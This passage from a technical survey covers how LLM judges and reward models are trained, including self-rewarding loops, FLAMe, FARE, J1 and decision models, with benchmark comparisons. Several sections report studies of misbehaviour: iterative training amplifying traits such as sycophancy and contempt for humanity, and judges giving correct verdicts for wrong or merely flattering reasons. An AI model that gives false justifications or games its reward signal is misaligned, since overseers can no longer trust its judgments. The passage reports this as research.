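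A self-rewarding loop can also stop producing a useful training signal. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) found that the model's internal representations of its better and worse responses grew more alike over the rounds, until the model learned almost nothing from comparing them. The Self-Taught Evaluator is less exposed to this problem because the worse response always answers a different question.

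In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested directly for amplification. They gave models a trait such as superstitious optimism, sycophancy or contempt for humanity, then repeatedly trained new models on the previous one's outputs. They counted a trait as amplified if it scored at least 15 points above its starting level, on a 100-point scale, from the fourth round on.

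When each round of supervised fine-tuning restarted from the original model, traits mostly faded or stayed level. They rarely grew, and small changes in the setup could prevent growth. In one setting, the superstitious trait grew with 24 starting examples but almost disappeared by the sixth round with 26. In a related experiment that used free-form documents instead of chat responses, only 12 of 270 runs showed amplification. With larger datasets, the trait could persist for 20 rounds without growing.

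When Roe and colleagues instead used preference optimization and carried the weights over from round to round, traits grew reliably, in some runs to an extreme. Restarting from the original model mostly stopped this. The Self-Taught Evaluator uses supervised fine-tuning with restarts, which is the safer combination, but its filter could favor some errors, and Roe and colleagues did not test for that.

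*J-Zero* (2026) describes a judge that kept improving. One model writes tasks, another solves them, and the judge scores the solutions. All three adapt over the rounds without outside data. The judge's average on RM-Bench rose every round, from 92.61 to 93.95. Most of the gain came from the chat category, which rose 3.70 points and is closest to the tasks in the loop. A slow collapse would have shown up on an outside test like this one, but a bias that RM-Bench doesn't cover could still have grown.

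*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also gives a theoretical argument that self-rewarding loops recover from a poor start. It measures a model's uncertainty by κ, the average over prompts of 1/p, where p is the probability the model gives its most likely response. If p is 0.5 on every prompt, κ is 2, and if p is 0.01 on every prompt, κ is 100.

They prove that a single round can fail badly when κ is large compared with the number of training examples. But the influence of the starting κ shrinks exponentially over repeated rounds, provided the model maintains some minimum confidence and clearly ranks one response above the others.

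The proof guarantees that the model becomes stable and consistent, but not that it becomes correct, because the reward is the log-probability that the model itself assigns to a response. In the ideal case, with the update strength set to 1, each round squares the probability of every response and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a model starts with a 60% probability of giving a wrong answer and 40% of giving the right one, the wrong answer's probability rises to 69% after one round, 84% after two, and 96% after three.

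Wang and colleagues' results for the Self-Taught Evaluator suggest at most mild drift. Its reasoning score fell by 2.9 points after the third round, and its chat score ended 1.0 point below the seed model's. But scores also fell in the loop that used human labels, where chat dropped from 96.9 to 94.1 over four rounds and reasoning dropped from 87.8 to 85.1 in the last round, so bad synthetic labels are probably not the only cause. Repeated training on self-written judgments may weaken some abilities regardless of the labels, or the drops may just be noise.

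Restarting from the seed with fixed labels probably preserves the seed model's errors more than it amplifies them. But if the seed model makes the same mistake as a label, the judge's verdicts match that label in most of the 15 samples, and the filter never removes the mistake. A direct test would plant known wrong labels in the data and measure how often the judge's verdicts match them in each round.

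### From a large text judge to a small image judge

Wang and colleagues needed a seed model that was already capable and aligned. They used only a 70-billion-parameter model and did not test whether the method works on smaller ones. They also trained judges only to compare pairs of responses, and Zangooei and colleagues later found that this training alone does little to improve scoring of single responses.

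Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, tried a similar loop starting from a much smaller model, an 11-billion-parameter Llama that takes images as well as text. It judged answers to questions about pictures. The same model wrote all the responses and judgments, so the loop used no stronger model at any stage.

For captions and other long answers, the model wrote a response and then altered a few details to make a worse one, for example turning a busy downtown into a quiet suburb. For questions with short answers, it answered each question 16 times. The most common answer became the better response if it appeared at least five times, and a different answer became the worse one. The filter was stricter than Meta's earlier one in requiring the judge to reach the labeled verdict with the responses in both orders. Each round continued training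 the previous judge instead of restarting from the seed.

The share of pairs that passed the filter rose from 19% with the untrained model to 43% by the fourth round. Random guessing would pass 25%, so the untrained model was probably choosing by position much of the time. The increase is encouraging, but it measures agreement with the labels, which would also rise if the judge were learning the labels' mistakes.

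Outside tests suggest that much of the improvement was real. Accuracy on VL-RewardBench, a test set for judges of image-and-text responses, went from 38.3% to 45.2%, 52.1%, 48.8% and finally 53.8% (the paper's abstract gives 51%). The 53.8% is about level with the 53.9% scored by a Llama model eight times the size. On a second set, Multimodal RewardBench, accuracy rose only from 49.9% to 53.9%. The scores may be slightly inflated because Lin and colleagues used both benchmarks to decide when to stop.

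Gains depended on what the pairs covered. On VL-RewardBench, accuracy at spotting hallucinations rose from 30.4% to 51.4%, which makes sense for a judge trained to notice altered details. Safety accuracy rose only from 31.7% to 32.9%, and the data generation never asked for harmful responses. On captions from NoCaps, a collection with an unusually wide range of objects, accuracy at picking the more correct caption fell from 58% to 52%.

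The judge's reasons seemed to improve along with its verdicts. In one example, two captions described a picture of a red bus, but one called the bus blue. The first-round judge chose the correct caption for being "more detailed and engaging", while the third-round judge's explanation cited the wrong color in the other caption. In a blind comparison of 20 examples, the later reasoning was better in 55% of cases and the earlier reasoning in 10%. Twenty examples are too few to be conclusive, but the difference is large.

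Lin and colleagues also compared majority-vote labels with labels based on the true answers. Surprisingly, the majority vote produced better judges, by 8.6% on reasoning in VL-RewardBench and 9.5% on visual questions in Multimodal RewardBench. This was partly because the judge's verdicts matched more of the majority-vote labels, which left more pairs in that dataset. When they cut the two datasets to the same size, the majority vote still produced better judges, but by a smaller margin.

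Lin and colleagues explain the rest by arguing that a correct label doesn't guarantee a sound judgment. In one example, a response misread a number in an image by adding a digit. The judge correctly chose the other response, but its stated reason was that this response described the font and layout, and it didn't mention the extra digit. Rejection sampling keeps a judgment like this because it checks only the verdict. It is less clear why majority voting would do better here, and they offer that part only as a hypothesis.

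## Foundational autoraters trained on large pools of ratings

The judges in Meta's self-taught loop learned only to compare two responses. Developers also need judges that can check summaries against their sources, find the first wrong step in a solution, and rate single replies. One approach is to train a single model on many grading tasks at once, using ratings that other researchers have published. Google tried this in July 2024 with FLAMe, which was trained only on human-labeled data. Salesforce followed in October 2025 with FARE, which also uses labels from models and programs.

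### FLAMe's pool of ratings

Vu, Krishna and colleagues (2024) collected 5.3 million judgments from public datasets for *Foundational Autoraters* and divided them into 102 training tasks. Each task applies one grading question to one dataset, so a dataset with ratings of both helpfulness and verbosity gives two tasks.

The researchers used only permissively licensed datasets and avoided labels written by models such as GPT-4, because such labels can be wrong and AI companies' terms of use often forbid customers from using a model's outputs to build a competitor. They spent three to four hours preparing each dataset, which involved reading the original paper, asking its authors about anything unclear, and writing grading instructions that stayed close to what the human raters had seen.

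The term "human judgments" doesn't strictly fit the whole pool. The pool includes pairs of correct and buggy programs, labeled by which program works rather than by a rater's opinion, and some ordinary instruction-following data to preserve the model's general abilities. More than half of the pool consists of pairwise comparisons and pointwise ratings, and the rest requires the model to choose a category or write an explanation.

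### One text format for every task

To train one model on all of these tasks, Vu and colleagues converted every example to the same layout of text in and text out. Here is one of their examples, shortened:

```
INSTRUCTIONS
title: Is all of the information in the summary attributable to the article?
description: Answer "Yes" or "No" and explain.
output_fields: answer, explanation

CONTEXT
article: Tower Hamlets Council said it would sell Draped Seated Woman ...
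summary: A Moore sculpture of a woman sitting on a concrete plinth ...

EVALUATION
answer: No
explanation: The article does not mention a concrete plinth.
```

The model receives the first two blocks and learns to write the third. A pairwise comparison has the same layout, with two responses in the context block and a choice in the evaluation block. A user can define a new grading task by writing new instructions.

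The starting model was PaLM-2-24B, a Google model with 24 billion parameters. Larger datasets got more weight in the training mixture, up to a cap that kept small datasets from being underrepresented. Training ran for 30,000 steps of 32 examples, or 960,000 examples, so it covered less than a fifth of the pool. That was enough to raise the model's score from 62.9 to 86.0 on RewardBench and from 54.8 to 81.1 on LLM-AggreFact, which tests whether a model can tell if a document supports a claim.

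### Two variants tuned for RewardBench

The first variant, FLAMe-RM, was trained for 50 more steps on an equal mix of four preference datasets covering chat, reasoning and safety. Its RewardBench score rose from 86.0 to 87.8. At eight examples per step, this took only 400 examples, all from datasets that FLAMe had already trained on. The gain came mostly from hard chat, which rose from 66.2 to 75.7, while ordinary chat fell from 94.7 to 92.2. So few examples from familiar datasets probably taught the model nothing new about quality and only changed how it weighted criteria it had already learned.

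For the second variant, FLAMe-Opt-RM, Vu and colleagues measured what each dataset contributes and set the mixture accordingly. They call the method tail-patch tuning.

1. Take a partly trained copy of FLAMe.
2. Train it on a single task for up to 3,000 steps.
3. Rate the effect on each RewardBench category, from +2 for a clear and stable improvement to −1 for harm.
4. After doing this for every task, give each one a weight in a new mixture and train PaLM-2-24B on that mixture from the start.

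A generally helpful task gets a weight of 100,000, plus 30,000 for each category it especially helps, so one that especially helps hard chat and safety gets 160,000. Tasks with no clear benefit get 3,000, and the two best tasks in each of three weak categories get 200,000. Vu and colleagues chose these numbers mostly by intuition.

FLAMe-Opt-RM scored 87.0 after 5,000 training steps of eight examples each, or 40,000 examples in total, about 25 times fewer than FLAMe used. That total excludes the training needed to find the mixture, which could take up to 306,000 steps (3,000 for each of 102 tasks), ten times as many as FLAMe's whole training run. Vu and colleagues point out that a developer needs to find the mixture only once per application and could use a smaller model to do it.

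A bigger problem is that RewardBench has no separate development set, so FLAMe-Opt-RM's training mixture was tuned on the test itself. The paper cites the model's results on other tests as evidence that it did not overfit. But it scored below plain FLAMe on seven of the other eleven test suites. On one of those seven, which involves choosing the better continuation of a text, it scored 48.7 against FLAMe's 69.9. The new mixture seems to suit RewardBench better than grading in general.

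### FLAMe's results on other tests

Vu and colleagues report that FLAMe models beat the OpenAI and Anthropic models of the time on 8 of 12 test suites. That total uses the best of the three FLAMe variants on each suite, and no single variant won more than six. One of the eight wins was on HelpSteer, a dataset that FLAMe had trained on. Another was on RewardBench, although Google's own Gemini 1.5 Pro scored slightly higher there. Outside RewardBench, each task had at most 256 test examples, so a lead such as 57.5 to 56.9 on judging poems could easily be due to chance. FLAMe trailed on comparing literary translations and on judging long answers.

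FLAMe did well on CoBBLEr, a test of six judge biases where 0 means no bias. It averaged 0.13, compared with 0.31 for GPT-4, whose figures come from a 2023 paper. The gap was widest in how much seeing the name of the model that wrote each response affected the verdict (0.09 for FLAMe and 0.79 for GPT-4). Being told that most people prefer one response influenced FLAMe (0.18) but not GPT-4 (0.00), although Vu and colleagues describe FLAMe as better than or level with GPT-4 on all six biases.

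FLAMe was also used to choose the best of ten programs that a weaker model had written for the same problem. With programs from CodeGen-16B, the share of problems solved rose from 21.2% to 31.1%, while a perfect judge would have reached 46.9%. With programs from OpenAI's davinci-002, it rose from 17.6% to 22.6%, while a perfect judge would have reached 63.4%. FLAMe therefore achieved 39% of the possible gain in the first case and only 11% in the second.

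### FARE adds synthetic data and newer responses

For FARE, Xu and colleagues assembled 2.5 million training samples, of which 1.4 million came from existing datasets. They accepted labels from strong models as well as people, and mostly chose datasets from 2024 onward because these contain responses from more recent models. The existing data mainly covered chat and included few hard reasoning problems and few examples of checking a single answer. To fill these gaps, the researchers created synthetic samples by injecting errors and by grading answers to problems with known solutions.

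The samples cover five grading tasks:

- choosing the better of two responses
- finding the first wrong step in a solution
- checking an answer against a reference answer
- checking an answer without a reference
- rating a single response from 1 to 5

Like the Self-Taught Evaluator, the FARE models are trained with rejection sampling, but each round takes a fresh batch of samples and continues from the current model instead of restarting from the original. The current model writes four judgments per sample. A round covers 50,000 samples for the 8-billion-parameter FARE-8B and 250,000 for FARE-20B, so one pass through the data takes about 50 rounds for FARE-8B and 10 for FARE-20B.

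Sampling four judgments instead of 15 makes the filter stricter. If each judgment has a 10% chance of matching a wrong label, that label gets through 34% of the time instead of 79%. The filter is just as likely to discard a hard sample with a correct label, but with 2.5 million samples, Xu and colleagues can more easily tolerate that loss.

FARE's developers also removed the written reasoning from 40% of the kept judgments for FARE-8B and 60% for FARE-20B, so that the models would learn to give a verdict alone when speed matters. FARE-8B was more accurate without reasoning, averaging 69.2 on five pairwise benchmarks compared with 66.0 with it. Written reasoning may therefore introduce as many mistakes as it corrects in a small model. Without reasoning, FARE-20B scored about the same on pairwise comparisons, but its score for finding wrong steps fell from 84.4 to 73.3.

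### FARE against its base model and GPT-5

FARE-20B started from gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The table compares these two models with a larger open model and GPT-5, neither of which had judge training. The JudgeBench and When2Call columns show position-consistent accuracy. PPE Correctness tests judges on pairs in which one answer is objectively right, and ProcessBench tests whether they can find the first wrong step in a math solution.

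| Model | JudgeBench | PPE Correctness | RM-Bench | When2Call | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 59.4 | 71.7 | 89.9 | 61.3 | 73.9 |
| FARE-20B | 64.3 | 74.4 | 90.5 | 76.7 | 84.4 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 70.3 | 77.8 | 92.0 | 70.0 | 83.5 |
| GPT-5 | 84.9 | 87.0 | 93.8 | 75.8 | 84.6 |

Training raised FARE-20B to GPT-5's level at choosing tools and finding wrong steps, which are narrow skills that its training data covered directly. On JudgeBench, it gained 5 points but remained 21 behind GPT-5. Part of that gap comes from thinking time, because Xu and colleagues ran the gpt-oss models at low reasoning effort and GPT-5 at medium. The comparison suits their goal of building a fast judge, but it doesn't isolate the effect of judge training.

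One practical test used FARE as a reranker, picking the best of ten answers from another model. Llama-3.1-8B solved 24.7% of a set of MATH problems on its own and 50.8% when FARE-20B chose among ten attempts, close to the 53.5% that a perfect judge would reach. When FARE-20B and gpt-oss-20B each had to write a critique before choosing, the results were 49.9% with FARE-20B and 29.8% with gpt-oss-20B.

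That is a far bigger difference than the benchmark scores suggest. FARE's training data included problems from the MATH dataset, and although Xu and colleagues filtered out text that overlapped with their tests, training on similar problems probably helped. On BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, FARE-20B raised the same model's score from 31.7% to 41.8%, out of a possible 56.8%. The smaller FARE-8B sometimes lowered scores. Qwen2.5-32B solved 75.2% of one set of math problems by itself, but 70.0% when FARE-8B chose among its answers.

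In the other role, FARE supplied the reward for training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions by reinforcement learning, checking whether each final answer matched a known one. With FARE-20B as the verifier, the trained model averaged 45.2 across six benchmarks, a relative gain of 14.1% over using a program that compares text and 9.4% over using a verifier trained for that dataset. Recognizing that two answers are equivalent is much easier than grading an essay, so the result is weak evidence of how well FARE would reward open-ended work.

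### Human or synthetic labels, and scale or method

Neither FLAMe nor FARE shows whether human labels are better than synthetic ones, because neither team trained the same model on each kind separately. FARE's results suggest that whether the data cover a task matters more than where the labels come from. FARE improved by more than 10 points both at finding wrong steps and at tool use, although its samples for the first all came from existing datasets and its samples for the second were largely synthetic.

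Pooling old human ratings has a drawback, because the age of the data also matters. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges on pairs of answers from older, weaker models and tested them on pairs from newer, stronger ones. Each pair contained one right and one wrong answer from the same model. On math problems, every judge did worse on the newer answers.

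Some of that drop could be because strong models make subtler mistakes. But retraining on newer answers consistently raised accuracy, so part of the problem was outdated training data. Judges trained on newer answers also did well on older ones, which makes updating a judge fairly safe. Accuracy also fell on questions that were not in the training data, even when the answers came from the same models.

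Xu and colleagues credit FARE's performance to the scale of its data, and contrast FARE with recent judges trained on fewer examples with more elaborate methods. J1-70B, trained by reinforcement learning on 22,000 pairs, scored 60.0 on JudgeBench, compared with 64.3 for FARE-20B. However, gpt-oss-20B already scored 59.4 before any judge training, so most of FARE-20B's score came from its starting model. FLAMe-Opt-RM provides a different kind of evidence against scale, since it was trained on 40,000 chosen examples and scored higher on RewardBench than a model trained on 960,000.

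The evidence that more training data reduces inconsistency is stronger. FARE-8B gave the same verdict regardless of which response came first on 82.3% of pairs, up from 72.6% before training, and its consistency rose steadily as it was trained on more data. An earlier run that started from a different Qwen model showed the same pattern.

### Whether a specialized judge is still worth training

General models have improved a great deal since FARE's release. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 judges and reward models in September 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra judged 93.1% of JudgeBench pairs correctly. Each pair was shown only once, so this score can't be compared directly with FARE's position-consistent score. In the same study, Skywork-Reward-V2, a specialized 8-billion-parameter reward model, scored 94.0% on RewardBench, above GPT-6's 92.5%, but only 71.1% on JudgeBench.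 A small specialist can match the best general models on ordinary preferences and still be far behind them at working out which answer is correct.

Other 2026 comparisons are mixed. *JudgePanel* (2026) found that specialized judges do not consistently beat general models, and that even those with 70 billion parameters, including the Self-Taught Evaluator, performed unevenly across four benchmarks. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) concludes that most specialized judges are too limited for general use, though it mentions testing only one, Prometheus 2. *FairJudge* (2026), however, trained judges with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters and found benefits that model size alone could not explain, including closer agreement with human labels on the PandaLM test set.

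The best remaining argument for training a judge is cost. In Li and colleagues' timing test, GPT-6 cost about $12 per 1,000 judgments, and that cost recurs with every new model version or dataset. *Our Own Jev* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter judge that took 42 minutes to train on one GPU. It needs 0.049 GPU-hours to grade 1,000 user sessions, which is about 10 cents if a GPU costs $2 an hour. The frontier model in the same comparison cost about $6.30.

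Running your own judge also keeps private data in-house, and scores stay comparable over time because the judge changes only when you retrain it. The judge is also easy to adapt. FARE-20B was already nearly 12 points more accurate than gpt-oss-20B at judging software tests, and Xu and colleagues raised its accuracy by about 10 more points by training it on 15,000 more coding pairs.

Specialized judges now also face competition on price. In September 2026, TypeSafe introduced Jev, a decision model that answers multiple-choice and yes-no questions with a probability for each option and writes no text. It can be used for many kinds of decision besides grading. Li and colleagues found that Jev cost $0.044 per 1,000 judgments and typically answered in 0.15 seconds, while GPT-6 cost 277 times as much. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language-model judges cost 29 to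 325 times as much as Jev for the same rubric grading.

Jev matched GPT-6 on RewardBench but scored 78.6% on JudgeBench, almost 15 points lower. Li and colleagues describe the difference as one between reading and deriving. Jev did about as well as GPT-6 when the verdict was visible in the text, as with a refusal or a claim that contradicts its source. It fell behind when it had to work something out, most of all on logic puzzles, where it got 68% right and GPT-6 got 96%.

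Jev was usually unsure when it was wrong, so Li and colleagues accepted its confident verdicts and sent the other 31% of pairs to GPT-6. This combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone on 1,610 pairs, at 41% of the cost. On two harder sets of questions, it matched GPT-6's accuracy but sent GPT-6 74% of the pairs, so it saved only a quarter of the cost.

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, November 2026) tested 14 decision models and found another way to close the gap. GPT-5.6 wrote one short reference answer per question, and the decision model checked whether each response agreed with it. Eleven of the 14 then scored between 90% and 93% on JudgeBench, which is statistically indistinguishable from GPT-5.6 with reasoning. Picking the best of 16 responses cost half a cent per question using Jev with a reference, compared with about 8 cents using GPT-5.6 with reasoning. References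 help only when a question has one right answer. On RewardBench 2, which includes more open-ended questions, they lowered Jev's score from 81.7% to 75.4%.

Neither Li and colleagues nor Subramanian tested FARE, so nobody has shown that a decision model would beat it. Still, training a specialized judge now makes sense only for high volumes, private data, or criteria that general models handle badly. For a small number of hard judgments, a frontier model is better.

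Subramanian also tested whether small judges fail on hard questions because they are small, and found that the weakness came mostly from a lack of reasoning. A 4-billion-parameter decision model scored 68.3% on JudgeBench when it graded each response against a checklist. A general model of the same size scored 84.0% when it could reason at length before its verdict, but it took a median of 117 seconds per judgment on a laptop, compared with 0.7 seconds for the decision model.

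## Teaching judges to reason with reinforcement learning

Developers can train a judge's reasoning with the methods that work for math, even when the judge is comparing responses to a request with no correct answer, such as a request for a bedtime story. Once a pair of stories has a label for which one is better, a program can check the judge's verdict against the label, just as it checks a math answer against the known solution. This only works if the label is right, and synthetic labels are sometimes wrong.

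The Self-Taught Evaluator used labels only to filter out judgments with the wrong verdict. Other methods, some from as early as 2024, also train the judge on its failed judgments.

### EvalPlanner's plans and executions

In January 2025, Saha and colleagues introduced EvalPlanner, which splits a judgment into a plan, its execution and a verdict. For the training data, a Llama model wrote each plan from the user's instruction, without seeing the responses.

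In one example, the user gives a short description of a French pub called The Phoenix and asks for only its name and type. The judge plans to check that each response gives these two attributes, matches the description, and adds nothing else. Response A also gives the location and price range, so the judge chooses B. The judge criticizes both responses for writing "pub" instead of "French pub", which seems harsh but doesn't affect the verdict.

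For each training pair, the model wrote five plans and executed each one eight times, four times with the responses in each order. Training then had three stages:

1. Fine-tune the model on one correct judgment per pair, using 5,000 pairs.
2. Apply DPO to the same pairs, with a correct judgment as the preferred output and an incorrect one as the rejected output.
3. Have the improved model write new judgments for the remaining 17,000 or so pairs, and apply DPO again.

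Training on incorrect judgments as well as correct ones helped. In a smaller experiment with 2,500 math problems, the model scored 84.0 on RewardBench before training and 86.2 after learning to give verdicts without reasoning. Fine-tuning on correct reasoning instead gave only 86.8, but adding DPO, which also uses the incorrect judgments, raised the score to 90.5.

Training on fresh judgments also helped. After one round of DPO, the model scored 92.3 with 5,000 training pairs and 92.5 with all 22,000. Splitting the 22,000 pairs into two rounds, with the model from the first round writing the judgments for the second, raised the score to 93.9.

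### J1 and the GRPO advantage

Meta's J1, from May 2025, has the judge write new judgments throughout training, five for each prompt. A judgment gets a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. J1 uses the same 22,000 synthetic pairs as EvalPlanner, so differences between their results mostly reflect the training method.

Each pair appears in both orders in the same training batch. This allows a stricter consistency reward, which is 1 only if the judge is right in both orders.

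J1 learns through GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which compares each judgment with the others in its group. The advantage of judgment i, which sets how strongly training encourages or discourages it, is:

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose three of five judgments are right. The rewards are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.49. Each right judgment has an advantage of (1 − 0.6) / 0.49 = 0.82, and each wrong one has −1.22. Training makes every word of the right judgments more likely and every word of the wrong ones less likely. If only one judgment were right, it would have an advantage of 2.0 and the others −0.5, so training reinforces a right judgment more strongly when right judgments are rare.

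If all five judgments earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from the group. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) uses the share of such groups to measure how much learning signal a GRPO run receives. A judge that is right 90% of the time, independently on each attempt, gets all five right on 59% of prompts, so much of the data becomes useless as the judge improves.

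Wrong labels do more harm. A judge that usually reaches the right verdict will still occasionally match a wrong label. If it does so once in five attempts, that bad judgment gets an advantage of 2.0.

### Training a pointwise judge on pairwise labels

The same pairs can train a judge that scores one response at a time, even though no response has been labeled with a score. *J1* does this by splitting each pair into two prompts. The judge scores each response from 0 to 10, to one decimal place, and a program gives a reward of 1 if the better response scored higher.

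The order of presentation can't affect a pointwise judge, because it scores each response separately. But the reward depends only on which score is higher. Scores of 9.2 and 9.1 get the same reward as scores of 8 and 2, so the training doesn't give a score of 7 any fixed meaning. Zangooei and colleagues later found a similar weakness in judges trained only on pairs.

### J1's results

The table compares the 70-billion-parameter J1 with the Llama model it started from, EvalPlanner trained from the same model, and DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model almost ten times the size. The JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval columns show position-consistent accuracy. PPE Preference consists of human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different models.

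| Model | RewardBench | JudgeBench | RM-Bench | FollowBenchEval | PPE Correctness | PPE Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 85.4 | 48.6 | 69.5 | 52.2 | 65.7 | 65.9 |
| EvalPlanner-70B | 93.8 | 56.6 | 82.1 | 65.4 | 70.2 | 65.6 |
| J1-70B | 93.3 | 60.0 | 82.7 | 69.3 | 72.9 | 66.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.6 | 68.9 | 88.6 | 71.7 | 76.5 | 68.0 |

J1 improved greatly on its starting model, but its lead over EvalPlanner is small, at about 12 pairs out of 350 on JudgeBench and about 8 out of 205 on FollowBenchEval. Reinforcement learning made a bigger difference to the 8-billion-parameter models. On JudgeBench, J1-8B scored 42.0, while EvalPlanner-8B scored 30.2, below the untrained Llama model's 32.3.

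The most disappointing result is on PPE Preference, the test closest to matters of taste. J1-70B's agreement with people was only 0.4 points higher than the untrained model's, although more than three quarters of its training pairs came from ordinary chatbot requests. Checkable labels allow training on subjective requests, but a judge may not learn much about people's preferences from labels built from deliberately altered questions.

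*JudgePanel* notes that Meta has not released J1's code or models, so other researchers can reuse the recipe but can't test the judge itself.

### What J1's ablations show

In one ablation (an experiment that changes one part of a method), the researchers gave wrong verdicts a negative reward instead of 0. This should make almost no difference in GRPO, because when there are only two possible rewards, the advantages are the same whatever their values. Yet J1-8B's score rose from 42.0 to 44.9 on JudgeBench and fell from 48.3 to 42.0 on FollowBenchEval. These changes are probably due to chance, and they suggest how much results on small test sets vary between training runs.

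J1-8B's JudgeBench score rose from 42.0 to 45.4 with the consistency reward, but the difference could be chance. The evidence from PPE Correctness is stronger because it has 12,700 pairs. On that benchmark, the share of verdicts that changed with the order of the responses fell from 36.8% to 28.7%. Accuracy in a single order went from 59.2% to 58.4%, so the reward made the judge more consistent but no more accurate. The main J1 models were trained on both orders but without this reward.

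The next table compares pairwise and pointwise versions. "Correct" is position-consistent accuracy, and "unstable" is the share of pairs where a pairwise judge changed its verdict when the responses were swapped or a pointwise judge gave both responses the same score.

| Judge | PPE Correctness: correct | PPE Correctness: unstable | JudgeBench: correct | JudgeBench: unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
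| 8B pairwise | 39.1 | 36.8 | 42.0 | 27.7 |
| 8B pairwise, consistency reward | 43.9 | 28.7 | 45.4 | 26.0 |
| 8B pointwise | 53.8 | 9.4 | 57.7 | 8.0 |
| 70B pairwise | 61.2 | 21.9 | 60.0 | 20.6 |
| 70B pointwise | 65.0 | 13.7 | 60.0 | 16.6 |

For a small judge, scoring responses separately (pointwise judging) works much better than any attempted fix to the pairwise format. At 70 billion parameters, the advantage mostly disappears. The main drawback of pointwise judging is ties. The 70B pointwise judge scored 50.6% on PPE Preference, compared with 66.3% for the pairwise one, but averaging 32 scores per response raised it to 65.1%.

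J1's improvement did not come from longer reasoning. The pairwise judges' reasoning settled at about 500 tokens (words or parts of words), and the pointwise judges' at 300 to 400. A training bonus that encouraged more varied output made the reasoning longer but also more repetitive, and the JudgeBench score fell to 39.4. A version of Llama-3.3-70B trained on 800,000 long reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 scored 46.0 on JudgeBench, lower than the original Llama.

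J1-8B did about equally well whether its prompt asked for a separate plan, as in EvalPlanner, or just for reasoning. The researchers credit J1's results to the model learning to set out criteria and write its own reference answers. But the prompt already asks for criteria and reference answers, so training probably improved these habits more than it created them.

### Right verdicts for bad reasons

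Rewarding a judge for correct verdicts can also reward bad reasoning, because a judge choosing between two responses can be right half the time by guessing. In math, rewarding the final answer mostly rewards good reasoning, since a solution with a serious mistake rarely ends in the right number. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured how often a correct verdict came with a flawed critique. The share was 26% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter judge trained with reinforcement learning. They counted a critique as flawed if it didn't match the human annotator's critique closely enough. The true shares may be lower, because a critique could be marked as flawed for giving a good reason that the annotator didn't mention.

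*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for ads for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. Response A goes over the limit and never names the product, so the human annotator prefers B. OpenAI's o3 model chooses B for these reasons. The smaller o3-mini also chooses B, but because B has emojis and a heading that reads "Under 100 Characters". It might also have chosen a response with the same heading and 300-character ads.

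They call it "deceptive alignment" when a judge gives wrong reasons for a correct verdict, but the term usually refers to a model that pretends to share its developers' goals.

Training on verdicts alone made the judge's reasons worse. In an experiment with a Qwen model, the share of human reasons that the judge also gave fell from 25% to 21%. The share of its reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. The judge seemed to choose a winner first and then justify the choice with praise.

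### Rewarding the reasons as well

To fix this, the researchers multiplied the verdict reward by a second reward for how well the judge's reasons match a list of human reasons, so a right verdict with no matching reasons earns nothing. Suppose the human list has four reasons and the judge gives three, of which the first and third match. The share of the judge's reasons that match so far is 1/1 at the first and 2/3 at the third, so the second reward is (1 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.42. If the second and third had matched instead, it would be (1/2 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.29, so the judge earns more by putting its important reasons first.

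Compared with rewarding verdicts alone, this raised the Qwen judge's score from 84.9 to 87.1 on RM-Bench and from 75.7 to 82.0 on JudgeBench. One-sided praise fell to almost zero. A policy trained with the judge as its reward model also wrote better creative pieces, according to the Arena Hard v2 benchmark.

The judge's reasons improved less than these scores suggest. Of the reasons humans gave, the share that the judge also gave rose from 25% to 37% on examples from HelpSteer3, the dataset that also supplied the training data. On creative-writing examples from other annotators, training on verdicts lowered the share from 24% to 17%, while training with the new reward left it almost unchanged at 25%.

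Rewarding reasons without verdicts failed, because the judge's verdicts stopped following from its own reasoning.

Human reasons are expensive, and most preference datasets have none. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* tries to stretch them by training a second model to predict how well a critique would match a human one, then using its predictions on pairs that have only a label. The predictor needs constant updating because the judge's critiques change during training. On seven test sets, the average rose from 61.6% with verdict rewards alone to 63.4%. (The paper prints 64.8% for the second average, but the seven scores it lists come to 63.4%.)

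### Learning from written feedback

Even a reward for good reasons is a single number for the whole judgment. Hong, Yu and colleagues (September 2026), in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, argue that this is a particular weakness for subjective requests. In math, the criterion is known to be correctness, and the judge has to apply it carefully. For a story or a chat reply, the judge also has to choose the right criteria, and a reward for the verdict doesn't show where that choice went wrong.

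The method uses an annotator's one- or two-sentence note explaining a label. Two copies of the same model, a teacher and a student, predict each next word of a judgment, but only the teacher is given the note. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's at every word, so the student learns more from words where the two differ more. Words that name or define criteria made up 17% of the judgments but accounted for 44% of the difference between teacher and student.

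In one judgment of a story, the student gave an 83% probability to "Originality" as the next criterion. The annotator stressed "factually verifiable" details in a note, and the teacher shifted toward words such as "Correctness" and "Fidelity".

Hong and colleagues also found that training worked better when it ignored the 70% of words where the note most increased the teacher's certainty. They believe that training on these words makes the student memorize a particular phrase, while training on the rest lets it still choose among several suitable criteria.

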